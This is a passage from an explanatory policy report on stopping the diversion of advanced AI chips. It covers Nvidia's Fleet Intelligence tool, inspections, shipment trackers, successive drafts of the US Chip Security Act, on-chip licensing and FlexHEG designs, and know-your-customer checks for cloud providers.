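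Some sellers may adopt Fleet Intelligence voluntarily. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional hub in Malaysia. The new US rules require licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, and Rudometkin complained that honest customers who had already passed screening faced another layer of compliance. But he said that if promising to install Fleet Intelligence helped to get exports approved, "by all means, we're going to do it". A licence that depends on the tool might therefore be a stronger incentive than an unspecified penalty from Nvidia.

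### How much of Nvidia's fleet is covered?

Nvidia did not publish how many of its chips are in use, so the share covered by the tool is unknown. The 100,000 chips would be 10% of one million, 2% of five million or 1% of ten million. Nvidia's own cloud service, DGX Cloud, runs on hundreds of thousands of chips, so the tool may cover fewer chips than Nvidia operates for itself. It probably covers a small share of all the chips the company has sold.

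Nvidia has also not given the share of chips at non-US neoclouds, which would be a more useful figure for the new requirement. The 100,000 figure dates from the opt-in period, when operators who enrolled presumably wanted the maintenance data and had little to hide. A smuggler had no reason to enrol. Coverage could grow quickly under the requirement and still miss the chips that matter most to BIS.

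### Inspections

An inspector can check things that software on the owner's server cannot reliably report, such as whether the building exists and has room for the chips. Avellar and Grunewald classify on-site inspection as an established method and describe how they think BIS or an approved auditor should conduct it.

The company first sends its export licence, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and shipping and receiving records. It also names the staff who will accompany the inspectors. On site, the inspectors check the staff's credentials, pick a random sample of chips and compare the serial numbers with the inventory. They also test whether the equipment works, because prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that smugglers showed inspectors replica servers. The inspectors photograph what they checked and write a report on any discrepancies.

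Inspections work best when the inspector knows which chips should be on site. BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require companies to keep inventory logs, but data centers with "validated end user" status, a form of advance approval, must keep them and report twice a year. Elsewhere, an inspector may have only a rough idea of how many chips to expect. That can be enough to expose a crude fraud, such as a company that has bought thousands of chips but whose building could hold only a few hundred.

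BIS has limited resources for such visits. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated, and they think the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for the agency for fiscal year 2027 would not fully close the gap. That sum covers all of BIS's work, so it does not show how many inspectors are available for data centers. Approved outside auditors could add capacity, but BIS has no system for accrediting them.

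Sellers also make visits. Nvidia says it will continue "post-shipment verifications" at customer sites, but doesn't say how many visits it makes, who makes them or what they check. These visits probably deter some careless buyers, but Nvidia has a commercial interest in the result, and outsiders can't judge how thorough the visits are. Newsday reports that BIS's rules for selling H200s to China do require a third party to review the chips, but before export rather than at customer sites.

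Inspection by video would be cheaper than a visit, and arms inspectors have used cameras before. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating containers, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. For AI chips, Avellar and Grunewald propose either fixed cameras or a live walkthrough, in which an auditor tells staff where to point a camera and which rack to open. The auditor might ask them to hold up a code to show that the video is not a recording.

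Inspectors who visit only declared sites can miss activity elsewhere. The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Chip inspectors face the same difficulty, since a visit to Johor can show that chips are missing but not where they went.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose having owners send chips to inspectors, instead of the usual visit. BIS would pick a serial number at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Data centers already swap out faulty chips, so the extra disruption should be small. But BIS would need a registry of who owns which chip, and the embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a fake.

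### Trackers hidden in shipments

In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of servers containing advanced chips. Two people with direct knowledge said the authorities used them only in selected shipments under investigation (*US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, Reuters text in The Nation Thailand, 2025). The trackers also help investigators build cases against smugglers (Fortune, 2025).

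Hiding location trackers in shipments is a decades-old method that investigators have also used on other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts. In Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, five people in the server supply chain describe trackers in shipments from Dell and Super Micro, with chips from both Nvidia and AMD. The trackers were usually hidden in the packaging, but Crouse (2025) adds in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* that some were inside the servers. A single shipment might contain both smartphone-sized trackers and much smaller ones.

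A hidden tracker works during shipping and storage, when pings and Nvidia's agent do not. It needs no help from the owner and works with any make of chip. However, it only follows the box or server it is attached to. A tracker in the packaging can no longer be used to locate the chips once they are unpacked, and a smuggler who finds it can leave it in a warehouse.

Reuters could not determine how often the authorities had used trackers on chip shipments or when they had started. The authorities need a reason to suspect a shipment before they track it, so the method is better suited to confirming a tip than to finding out how much smuggling there is.

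## What would the Chip Security Act require, and are the objections to it sound?

The Chip Security Act is a bill in the US Congress that would make the Commerce Department require checks against the diversion of AI chips sold abroad. As introduced in May 2025, it would have required location verification on every exported chip it covered. Later drafts would also accept inspections or a company's signed statement that its chips are accounted for. Some of the strongest objections apply mainly to the first version.

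### The bill as introduced

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the Senate as S. 1705. A week later, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 3447 in the House, also called the *Chip Security Act* (2025), with the same central requirement. He leads the bill with Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat.

The bill would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require that covered products have location verification before being exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It covered products under certain export classification codes, chiefly 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers containing them.

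The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, as long as it used techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. So even this version did not require Nvidia to redesign its chips. A firmware update that let existing chips respond to timed challenges might have been enough. Chips already in foreign data centers would have come under the rule only when someone next transferred them.

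Companies with an export licence or other authorization would also have had to report promptly to BIS if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target of tampering. The duty to report wrong users covered cases that location checks cannot detect. If an approved buyer in Johor sold its servers to an unapproved company in the same building, pings would show no change, but an exporter that learned of the sale would have had to report it.

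The Commerce and Defense departments would then have had a year to study further mechanisms. These included ways to verify what a chip is computing and ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could mean slowing them down or shutting them off. The bill had no waiver, and if the Secretary judged any of these mechanisms appropriate, he would have had to require them within two years of completing the study.

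### How the text changed

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a substitute text from July 2025, extended the deadline to one year. It also changed "outfitted with" a mechanism to "secured by" one. The second change matters because a programme of inspections could arguably secure a chip after it ships, even though a chip cannot be outfitted with an inspection beforehand. In August 2025, Huizenga made that reading explicit in a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), which listed inspections among the acceptable mechanisms.

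The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute for the introduced bill on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to the committee record in Congress Docket's *Various Measures* (2026), although Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. Prosecutors had announced the Super Micro indictment a week earlier.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) outlines the committee's version of the bill. Under that version, BIS would require exporters to build security mechanisms into the supply chain, "potentially including on-site audits, legal attestations, or location trackers". A "legal attestation" here is a company's formal statement, not the signed proof that a chip produces.

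Huizenga's drafts from before and after the committee vote cover deadlines, waivers and kill switches, which the estimate does not. Provisions that appear in both drafts were probably in the committee's version too. The later draft is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June.

| Provision | As introduced, May 2025 | Draft of August 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
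|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Controlled AI chips and computers containing them | Those marketed for AI data centers | Those designed or marketed for data centers, excluding CPUs and network switches |
| What Commerce must require | Location verification | A mechanism that "permits location verification" | Reliable verification of whether a product has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern |
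| Mechanisms | Software, firmware, hardware or physical | Adds examples: inspections, company certifications, pings or other methods | Similar examples, with more organizations able to make the company statement |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year, with a report to Congress after 210 days |
| Reporting diversion | Compulsory for holders of an authorization | Compulsory for holders of an authorization | Left to Commerce, and may include failed checks |
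| Further mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce must require those it identifies | Commerce may require them |
| Waiver | None | Only after other export powers have failed | Under three conditions, with 30 days' notice to Congress |
| Kill switches and geofencing | No clause | The bill does not require them | The bill does not direct Commerce to require them |

The June amendment defines a "destination of concern" as a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary names. The original scope was broader, covering any wrong location or user. Moving a server from Malaysia to Thailand without permission would not count unless the Secretary had named Thailand. Delay-based checks suit the narrower scope because they are much better at ruling out China than at confirming a chip's address.

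The introduced bill required a company to report credible information that something was wrong. The amendment would instead let Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip has *not* gone to a destination of concern. This suits pings better, because they can fail to show that a chip is outside China but cannot prove that it is there. However, BIS could also receive many reports caused by bad internet connections.

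The clause on kill switches and geofencing does not forbid Commerce to require them. A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing stops it from working outside a permitted area. The amendment provides only that nothing in the Act "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require either one, and another clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. The amendment probably offers more reassurance by dropping the planned study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips, along with the study of workload verification.

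### Does the later text compel location technology?

In coverage of the March vote, Asianet Newsable's *US House Panel Passes Chip Security Act to Curb Semiconductor Smuggling* reported that the bill "mandates location verification", and the Washington Examiner's editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* described it in much the same way. The Congressional Budget Office instead presents location trackers as one possibility among several.

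The budget office's reading is the better one. The office uses "potentially" and "or" to describe a requirement that an exporter could meet without any location technology. The lists in both of Huizenga's drafts also join inspections, company statements and pings with "or". The June amendment goes further by dropping "location verification" from the central requirement and stating that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to mandate a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware.

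Commerce could still require pings. The amendment would let it vary the mechanism by region and company, so it might accept a signed statement from an American cloud company in Germany but require timed ping replies from a little-known buyer in Malaysia.

The confusion is understandable because official descriptions of the bill differ. *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), a House Foreign Affairs Committee statement, summarizes the bill as requiring "chip security mechanisms", but it also quotes John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, praising the bill for "implementing location verification". Asianet Newsable based its report on a release from Moolenaar's committee. The two descriptions are compatible if location verification includes an inspector reading serial numbers in a data center, but most readers would take the phrase to mean technology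 in the chip.

### Where the bill stands

The bill had not become law as of mid-June 2026. WTFVote's *Chip Security Act*, a page on a bill-tracking site, still listed the committee vote as the latest action on H.R. 3447. Earlier that month, PolicySoup's *Chip Security Act* showed the Senate bill still in the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, which had received it in May 2025.

Huizenga has also tried to attach the Act to larger legislation. He drafted the June amendment for what appears to be the House's defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027. Congress passes a defense authorization act almost every year, so sponsors often use it to carry measures that might not pass alone. The filing does not show whether the House adopted the amendment or whether it reached the final act. The August 2025 draft was for the same part of an earlier House bill. That attempt evidently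 did not settle the matter, since the committee was still working on the Act the following March.

### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, objects that the technology is "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". MIT Technology Review reported the objection in November 2026, along with Foster's account that Nvidia had privately called location checks feasible. Nvidia did not confirm this. Foster is a leading supporter of the bill and was recounting a private conversation, so his account is weak evidence by itself.

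The H100 prototype and Nvidia's own optional program make it hard to argue that AI chips cannot take part in such a check at all. It is fairer to object that the check is untested, because nobody has published results from a large-scale trial. A check that is feasible with honest owners could still be too weak to catch a smuggler.

The objection was strongest against the 180-day deadline. The bill would have obliged Commerce to require some kind of location verification within six months, although the "feasible and appropriate" condition would have kept it from demanding technology that did not exist. Under the June amendment, Commerce would first assess the options with industry and outside experts, and would recommend only mechanisms that were technically feasible and cost-effective. It would have to propose a rule within 270 days of enactment and finish it within a year. That leaves as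 little as 95 days to take comments and revise the rule, which seems short for one that could affect every exported data-center AI chip.

Inspections are an established method, so a text that accepts them cannot be infeasible in the same sense, but it could still be impractical. The Congressional Budget Office expects the committee's version to require the equivalent of ten more full-time employees at BIS, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would write regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate includes no separate sum for inspecting data centers or running landmark servers, so exporters or outside auditors would presumably have to do most of the checking.

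### New security holes

Critics also argue that a mandated mechanism could give hackers a new way into chips. This concern is reasonable because a delay-based check needs code that answers messages from outside the data center, and a flaw in that code could expose a server that was previously unreachable.

How serious the flaw would be depends on what the code can do. If it can only sign a random number, an attacker who takes control of it may gain little beyond the ability to interfere with the location check. Code that can disable a chip would be far more dangerous, because a hacker or a hostile government could use it to shut down a data center. Talk of "backdoors" is so alarming because of code that can disable chips, which a location check does not need.

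The introduced bill handled this risk in the wrong order. It would have made the first round of mechanisms compulsory 180 days after enactment. It required Commerce to analyse whether new mechanisms would create vulnerabilities only for the second round, and that analysis was not due until a year after enactment.

The June amendment is better but does not remove the problem. Commerce would have to consult cybersecurity experts before choosing any mechanism, and the Act would not direct it to require one that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The August draft had the same clause without "meaningfully", so the newer wording seems to tolerate small risks. The Act still would not explicitly require a study of new vulnerabilities until the second year, when Commerce would consider improvements to mechanisms already in use. An exporter worried about this could ask to use inspections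 instead, which add no code to the chip.

### Lost sales

If American chips come with a location check and foreign ones do not, some customers may prefer the foreign ones because they worry about privacy or don't want the trouble. China's accusations that Nvidia's chips can be shut down remotely could also make customers warier of a mandated mechanism, even one that only reports location.

Supporters argue that the checks would increase sales because BIS could approve larger shipments to more countries if it could detect diversion. In *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries*, published by his office, Sen. Tom Cotton claims that better security would let the United States keep expanding access to its technology. Richard Rudometkin is willing to install Fleet Intelligence in return for export approvals, which suggests that some sellers would accept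 such a trade.

The later drafts offer exporters incentives in return for the added burden, but those incentives would depend on later decisions. The August draft told Commerce to develop incentives, including faster licensing, for products with any improved mechanisms that the department identified after further study. The June amendment also calls for incentives but does not specify them. Commerce would recommend possible relaxations of the export rules to Congress, but would not have to grant them. The Congressional Budget Office expects the committee's version to lead BIS to refuse more licences.

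The size of that burden is unclear. The budget office found that the bill's costs to private companies would stay below a legal threshold of $214 million a year, but that finding covers only the duty to supply information to Commerce. The office treats the security mechanisms as conditions of an export licence, which do not count as mandates on the private sector. Its estimate therefore does not show that the mechanisms would be cheap.

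Huizenga's answer to foreign competition is a waiver. Under the June amendment, Commerce would compare American and foreign chips every year. It could suspend requirements only if the mechanisms were an undue burden on US competitiveness and inconsistent with national security, and its other export powers had failed to deal with the volume of foreign chips. Nvidia therefore could not get a waiver just by showing that it had lost some customers. The waiver might also come too late, because those customers could sign long contracts with other suppliers before Commerce had enough data to prove the case.

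The worry about lost sales seems reasonable for customers who have a good alternative to American chips, but weaker for those who don't. Letting the Commerce Department vary the mechanism should help, because it could use the lightest checks where chips are least likely to be diverted.

Commercial interests affect the arguments on both sides. Nvidia, which has strongly opposed mandatory tracking devices, would bear much of the cost. Companies that sell location checks would gain most from a law that compelled exporters to buy them, so their claims that the technology is ready deserve as much caution as Nvidia's warnings. Under the later drafts, these companies would have to compete with auditors, and an American cloud provider might avoid paying either by certifying its own chips. Some supporters have nothing to sell, such as the security advocacy group FDD Action, whose *Action Alert* (2026)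 urges committee members to vote for the bill and presents it as a measure against smuggling.

### Government surveillance

A location check does not reveal what a customer is computing, so calling it "surveillance" greatly overstates what Commerce would learn. The bill as introduced raised a stronger privacy concern because it called for a study of workload verification, which could have led to a requirement to report what chips were doing. The June amendment omits that study and would not apply to chips in the United States.

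Every version of the bill would let Commerce keep a record of the location and "current end-user" of each covered chip. This power is more intrusive than the pings but has attracted less attention. The record could come to cover most advanced American chips abroad, and so become a valuable target for spies. Someone marking up the August draft asked in brackets, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The June amendment answers that question only partly. It also widens the group that Commerce could ask for information, from companies with an export authorization to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding the chips.

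Supporters can reply that BIS already collects buyers' names when it grants licences, and that it cannot tell whether a chip is missing without knowing who should have it. These points justify recording owners and declared sites, but they are a weaker argument for recording every user. The amendment also does not define "end-user". For the rented server in Malaysia, the term could mean the company that owns the machine or the Singapore firm that trains models on it.

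The amendment's treatment of remote access is also unclear. In its first assessment, Commerce would look for ways to tell whether chips have been "illegally diverted or accessed", but the requirement that follows covers only diversion. An exporter could therefore satisfy the Chip Security Act by showing that the Malaysian server had never left its rack, without finding out who was using it. Congress has a separate bill about renting, the Remote Access Security Act.

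## Could a chip be made to run only under a licence?

A location check can alert an export-control agency to a missing chip, but the chip keeps working. On-chip licensing could stop the chip. A chip with this feature works fully only while it holds a valid, signed licence, and every licence expires. A smuggler who got such a chip to Shenzhen could use it until the licence expired, and would then need a new one.

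In May 2025, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, who helps lead the Chip Security Act in the House, was planning a bill to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from booting up. The Chip Security Act covers tracking, but its June 2026 text does not direct Commerce to require kill switches. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Foster said he would propose a stricter law in 2027, under which each advanced chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

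Isolating a stolen chip does not get around an expiring licence, because the holder has to obtain a new licence from outside to keep the chip running. Sending the chip a command to switch off would be simpler, but Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that no signal can reliably reach a chip in an unknown place if the holder has shielded it and disconnected it from the internet.

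### From the chip's identity to the licence's end

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives the most detailed design for chips that already exist. The design would work through an update to the chip's firmware, the low-level code that controls a device. Petrie calls it "offline licensing", a name two earlier reports had used for the general idea. The chip does not have to be online, because its owner can request licences by email or through a website.

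Suppose a data center in Johor has 2,000 AI chips. Each has an identification number that is very hard to change, and a secret key for attestation. The number ties a licence to one chip. Ideally, attestation would also show which licences the chip has used.

The owner sends the 2,000 numbers to a licensing authority. For each chip, the authority creates a small file containing the chip's number, a licence number and a computing allowance, and signs the file with its secret key. In Petrie's example, the allowance is 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work.

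When the chip starts up, it looks for a licence in its memory and checks four things:

- The identification number in the file is its own.
- The licence number is higher than that of any licence it has already used.
- The allowance is a reasonable figure, and not, for example, negative.
- The signature matches the authority's public key, which is part of the firmware.

If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the licence number so the owner cannot reuse the file. It then adds the allowance to a meter and works normally while the meter counts down.

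Petrie does not give a clock speed. At 2 billion cycles per second, which is close to an H100's top speed, the licence would last

$$\frac{10^{15}\ \text{cycles}}{2 \times 10^{9}\ \text{cycles per second}} = 500{,}000\ \text{seconds},$$

or about five days and 19 hours. If the Johor cluster started at midnight on 1 March 2027 and ran without a break, its licences would run out just before 7 p.m. on 6 March. An H100 can perform at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the 2,000 licences together would cover up to 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

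When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. If it finds none, it sends an error message and does no more computing. The chip is undamaged and works again once the owner loads a new licence.

The authority's power comes from being able to refuse renewal. If inspectors found that 300 of the chips had disappeared from Johor, it could stop renewing their licences. It could also ask applicants who owns the chips, what they are used for and where they are. But it would go on renewing the licence for the rented server in Malaysia unless someone told it about the tenant's parent company in Beijing.

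### How long a licence should last

A licence could carry an expiry date instead of a number of cycles, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner could not set back. Counting cycles avoids this problem but creates a smaller one, because in Petrie's design a chip loses the rest of its current licence when it powers off. A power cut in Johor on 3 March would waste about half the allowance on all 2,000 chips, and the owner would need spare licences to restart them.

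Short licences also use up memory. The chip has to record used licences somewhere that its owner cannot rewrite, and Petrie suggests microscopic fuses that the chip can blow only once. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. If it had 100 and blew one for each licence, six-day licences would use them all in about 19 months. Licences of 90 days, or about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> cycles, would take more than 24 years. However, with these longer licences, a smuggler could run a chip for up to three months after the authority decided to cut it off.

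Owners could weaken the system further by saving up licences. To prevent this, the authority could issue new licences only after the chip sent signed proof that it had used its earlier ones. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number each time it started and accept only a licence for that number. An old licence would then be useless, and the chip would not need to keep a record of used ones. But every restart would require a reply from the authority.

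### Firmware and the chips already sold

The lock is useless if the owner can install firmware that lacks it. Secure boot stops a chip from starting with firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. Rollback protection stops the owner from going back to an older signed version. Nvidia's documentation for the H100 mentions both, so Petrie concludes that the chip probably has the main features that licensing needs. It is unclear whether the H100's protected memory has room to record used licences.

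Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six, with deployment possible within a year in the best case. These were rough guesses, made without access to the chip's internal design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cautions that leading AI chips, including Nvidia's, lack a region that is reserved for security functions and therefore simpler to protect. Firmware is also vulnerable to physical attack on the chip.

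Getting the update onto chips already sold may be harder than writing it. Petrie suggests compelling owners to install it, or making it a condition of the warranty and of easier approval for future purchases. These incentives might persuade a cloud company that plans to buy more chips. A smuggler has no warranty to lose and can keep running the old firmware, so the update would do more to prevent future diversion than to control chips already smuggled.

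### A lock throughout the chip

New chips could have a much stronger lock. Petrie's 2025 design puts thousands of small circuits called "security blocks" throughout the chip. Each block does a simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or directing data, and stops when its own allowance reaches zero. Anyone trying to bypass the lock would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

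Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would add about 0.5% to the 80 billion in an H100. The main version of the block uses the random-number method, and its allowance returns to zero whenever the chip powers off. The block stores only the authority's public key, so an evader who took the chip apart would find no secret they could use to forge licences.

### FlexHEG

These designs only control whether a chip can run. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, could also restrict what the chip does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a secure "guarantee processor" that would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and inspect the data and instructions passing between them. An enclosure would surround both processors. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the system would erase the secret keys and could also blow fuses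 to disable the AI chip permanently.

The guarantee processor could require a licence only for computations above a certain size. A company that used its chips to answer customers' questions might never need one, while a company training a very large model would. Alternatively, the processor could enforce nothing and only sign statements about the work, for example that training a model took less than a certain amount of computing. This would let a developer prove that it had kept to a limit without revealing how the model worked.

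The rules could come from the chip's owner, a government or a group of states that had to agree on any change. To keep the rules current, the guarantee processor could block the AI chip unless the owner installed updates regularly, such as every three months. But there are some rules that no processor can enforce. For example, if a company uses AI to search for flaws in a computer system, the computation may be the same whether the company plans to repair the flaws or exploit them.

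Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how to add such a processor. On existing servers, it could be a plug-in board or a replacement for the network card, which already handles data sent between servers. Building it into the AI chip or its circuit board would be more secure, but would need the chip designer's help and years of preparation.

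The enclosure also needs development. IBM and Private Machines sell tamper-responding enclosures for cryptographic processors, and Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of the current models. AI chips come in different shapes and give off a lot of heat, so engineers would have to adapt the enclosures before using them in an AI data center.

### Limits on the links between chips

Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. A finished model can answer questions on a much smaller group of chips, and most of the data entering and leaving that group is text. A slow connection between groups of chips therefore hinders large-scale training much more than it hinders ordinary use.

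Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. This limit would split the 2,000 chips in Johor into sixteen separate groups. Each group could still serve customers, but the groups could not efficiently train one model together. Scher and Thiergart think the limit would require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code. However, inspectors would need physical access to make sure that nobody added a faster cable.

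*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar limit inside the hardware, using encrypted links that could cap the number of chips working together. The encryption would also help protect the owner's models from theft, which gives honest companies a reason to want it.

Network limits are better suited to a government that wants to sell chips for running models but not for training the largest ones. They would do little to keep chips away from a forbidden buyer, who could still use each group of chips separately. They may also become less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train models over slower connections.

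### What has been built

| Design | What it needs | Status in the published work |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing by firmware | An update signed by the chip's manufacturer, and security features that the H100 appears to have | Design on paper |
| Security blocks | A new chip | Design on paper |
| FlexHEG added to existing servers | A plug-in board or new network card, plus an enclosure | Prototype that measures power use |
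| FlexHEG built in | A new circuit board or chip, plus an enclosure | Design on paper |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Changes to network equipment, plus inspections or cameras | Proposal using mostly existing technology |
| Encrypted links with a cap | Encryption and a rule on group size in the chips or network cards | Proposal |

The FlexHEG prototype is far from the full design. Its detailed power measurements may help show what kind of work a chip is doing, but the full design also includes an enclosure and direct access to the chip's data. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. That period has passed, apparently without a public announcement of a finished system.

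Related controls exist in commercial products. Petrie and Aarne mention a processor inside many Intel CPUs that supports theft prevention and the licensing of particular features. In 2021, Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips. Petrie considers this harder than offline licensing because the chip had to recognize the type of work. These examples show that a manufacturer can restrict a chip after selling it, but none of them had to withstand a well-funded smuggler for years.

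### Mistakes and stolen keys

Critics of on-chip licensing often call it a kill switch. An authority can disable a chip without sending it a signal by refusing to renew its licence, and the chip then stops working a little later, when the current licence expires.

A software fault, a slow official or a broken internet connection could make a licence fail by mistake. The data center would then stop working, along with any hospital or bank that depends on it. A location check that fails by mistake is less disruptive, because it only gives an official a false alarm to investigate.

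For network failures, Petrie proposes licences that last at least several days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. Owners could also store several licences in advance. These measures would work well for a short outage, but the longer a chip can run without renewal, the longer a smuggler can use it too. They also don't help if the authority wrongly refuses renewal, so owners would need a quick way to appeal.

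A FlexHEG enclosure that permanently disables the chip when it detects tampering could also destroy expensive equipment if a repair set off a false alarm. An enclosure that only shows signs of tampering would avoid this, but inspectors would have to check it in person.

The authority's signing key is an obvious target for attackers, who could copy it to issue unlimited licences or destroy every copy to eventually stop all the chips that depend on it. Petrie's remedies include secure backups, different keys for different batches of chips, and a requirement that several organizations sign each licence.

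If a licence required signatures from any two of three organizations, a thief would need two keys, and the system would survive the loss of one. This would greatly reduce the danger of a single key being stolen, but it would not solve the problem of replacing keys after a successful theft. In the 2025 design, the public key is part of the circuit, so each chip in the affected batch would continue to accept the thief's licences for as long as it worked.

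### China's questions to Nvidia

A more basic objection from foreign buyers is that another country could turn off their computers. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims by American AI experts that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. It did not publish evidence that the H20 contained such technology.

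Nvidia replied that its products had no backdoors, or hidden ways past security controls, that would allow remote access or control, and that its chips neither had kill switches nor should have them. It argued that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). The newspaper also reports that Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, had confirmed discussions about changing chips to improve location tracking. He was not talking about remote shutdown, but his remarks gave Chinese officials some reason to ask what future chips might contain.

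Nvidia's argument is strongest against a secret mechanism. Engineers and customers could examine a published licensing system before anyone bought the chips, and the FlexHEG proposal calls for open designs for this reason. But publishing the design does not change who decides whether to renew a licence, and hackers could still find a flaw in the code.

*'Kill switch'* (Sharma, 2026) treats remote shutdown as a threat to national control over technology. It also acknowledges that there is no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting to disabling customers' chips over an export violation. Buyers' distrust is therefore mostly about what a supplier or its government might do in future, which is still a sensible concern for a country planning to run public services on imported chips. The worry about lost sales that Transformer reports for location tracking therefore applies more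 strongly to a licence.

FlexHEG's supporters reply that the enclosure's tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely. They add that several states could share control of the rules, which would make it harder for one of them to use the system against a rival. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* still acknowledges "significant potential for abuse" in any global system of this kind. Shared control might suit an international treaty, but it does not fit export controls well, because the United States would be unlikely to let other countries decide who may use its chips.

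Petrie replies that licensing might allow companies to sell chips to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. Some of those customers would probably accept a chip with a lock if the alternative were no chip at all. But China may not let its companies make that choice. Its regulator intervened over Nvidia's H20, which was designed to comply with American export rules, on the mere suspicion that the chip could be shut down remotely.

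## How does a cloud provider verify its customers?

A cloud provider can usually find out who is renting a server, because it signs a contract with the tenant and can ask questions before it provides any computing power. Neither a location check nor an on-chip licence reveals the tenant's identity.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts the checks that banks make into a procedure for verifying cloud customers. Avellar and Grunewald describe similar checks for companies that sell chips. Suppose the Singapore software firm with a parent in Beijing outgrows its single server and asks a neocloud in Johor to rent it 1,000 H100s for 90 days.

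### Tracing the owner

The provider first collects the firm's legal name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, articles of association, and the names of its directors and senior managers. For key staff and beneficial owners, Egan and Heim would also ask for date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of a government identity document. Most companies should have this information ready, because their banks ask for it too.

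The provider then compares the papers with sources the applicant does not control, such as government company registers. Singapore's register can confirm that the firm exists, but a front company would be listed there too.

Finding the beneficial owner takes more work. Suppose the founder owns 40% of the firm and a Cayman Islands holding company owns the other 60%. The provider has to ask who owns the holding company, and learns that the parent in Beijing does. If the firm refused to answer or gave a false name, the provider might have to commission an investigation, as banks sometimes do for high-risk customers. Heim and colleagues think cloud providers may need to do this when a well-funded applicant is hiding its identity.

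Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner, which is anyone who exercises substantial control over a company, or who owns or controls at least 25% of it. The percentage alone can mislead. If a businesswoman in Beijing owns 40% of the parent, and the parent owns 60% of the Singapore firm, her indirect share of the firm is 24%. That is just below the threshold, although she may well make the decisions.

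For export control, where the ultimate parent company is headquartered matters more than how much of the company any one person owns. The provider now knows that the applicant is a restricted-country company.

### Lists and stated purpose

Next, the provider screens the firm, its parent, its owners and its directors against government lists. Avellar and Grunewald name the Treasury's sanctions lists and four that BIS keeps: the Entity List, the Denied Persons List, the Unverified List and the Military End-User List. Commercial software can do most of the searching, but it can miss a hidden connection if its ownership data is incomplete or out of date.

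The provider can't approve the order just because the search finds no matches, since a company can be headquartered in Beijing without appearing on any of these lists.

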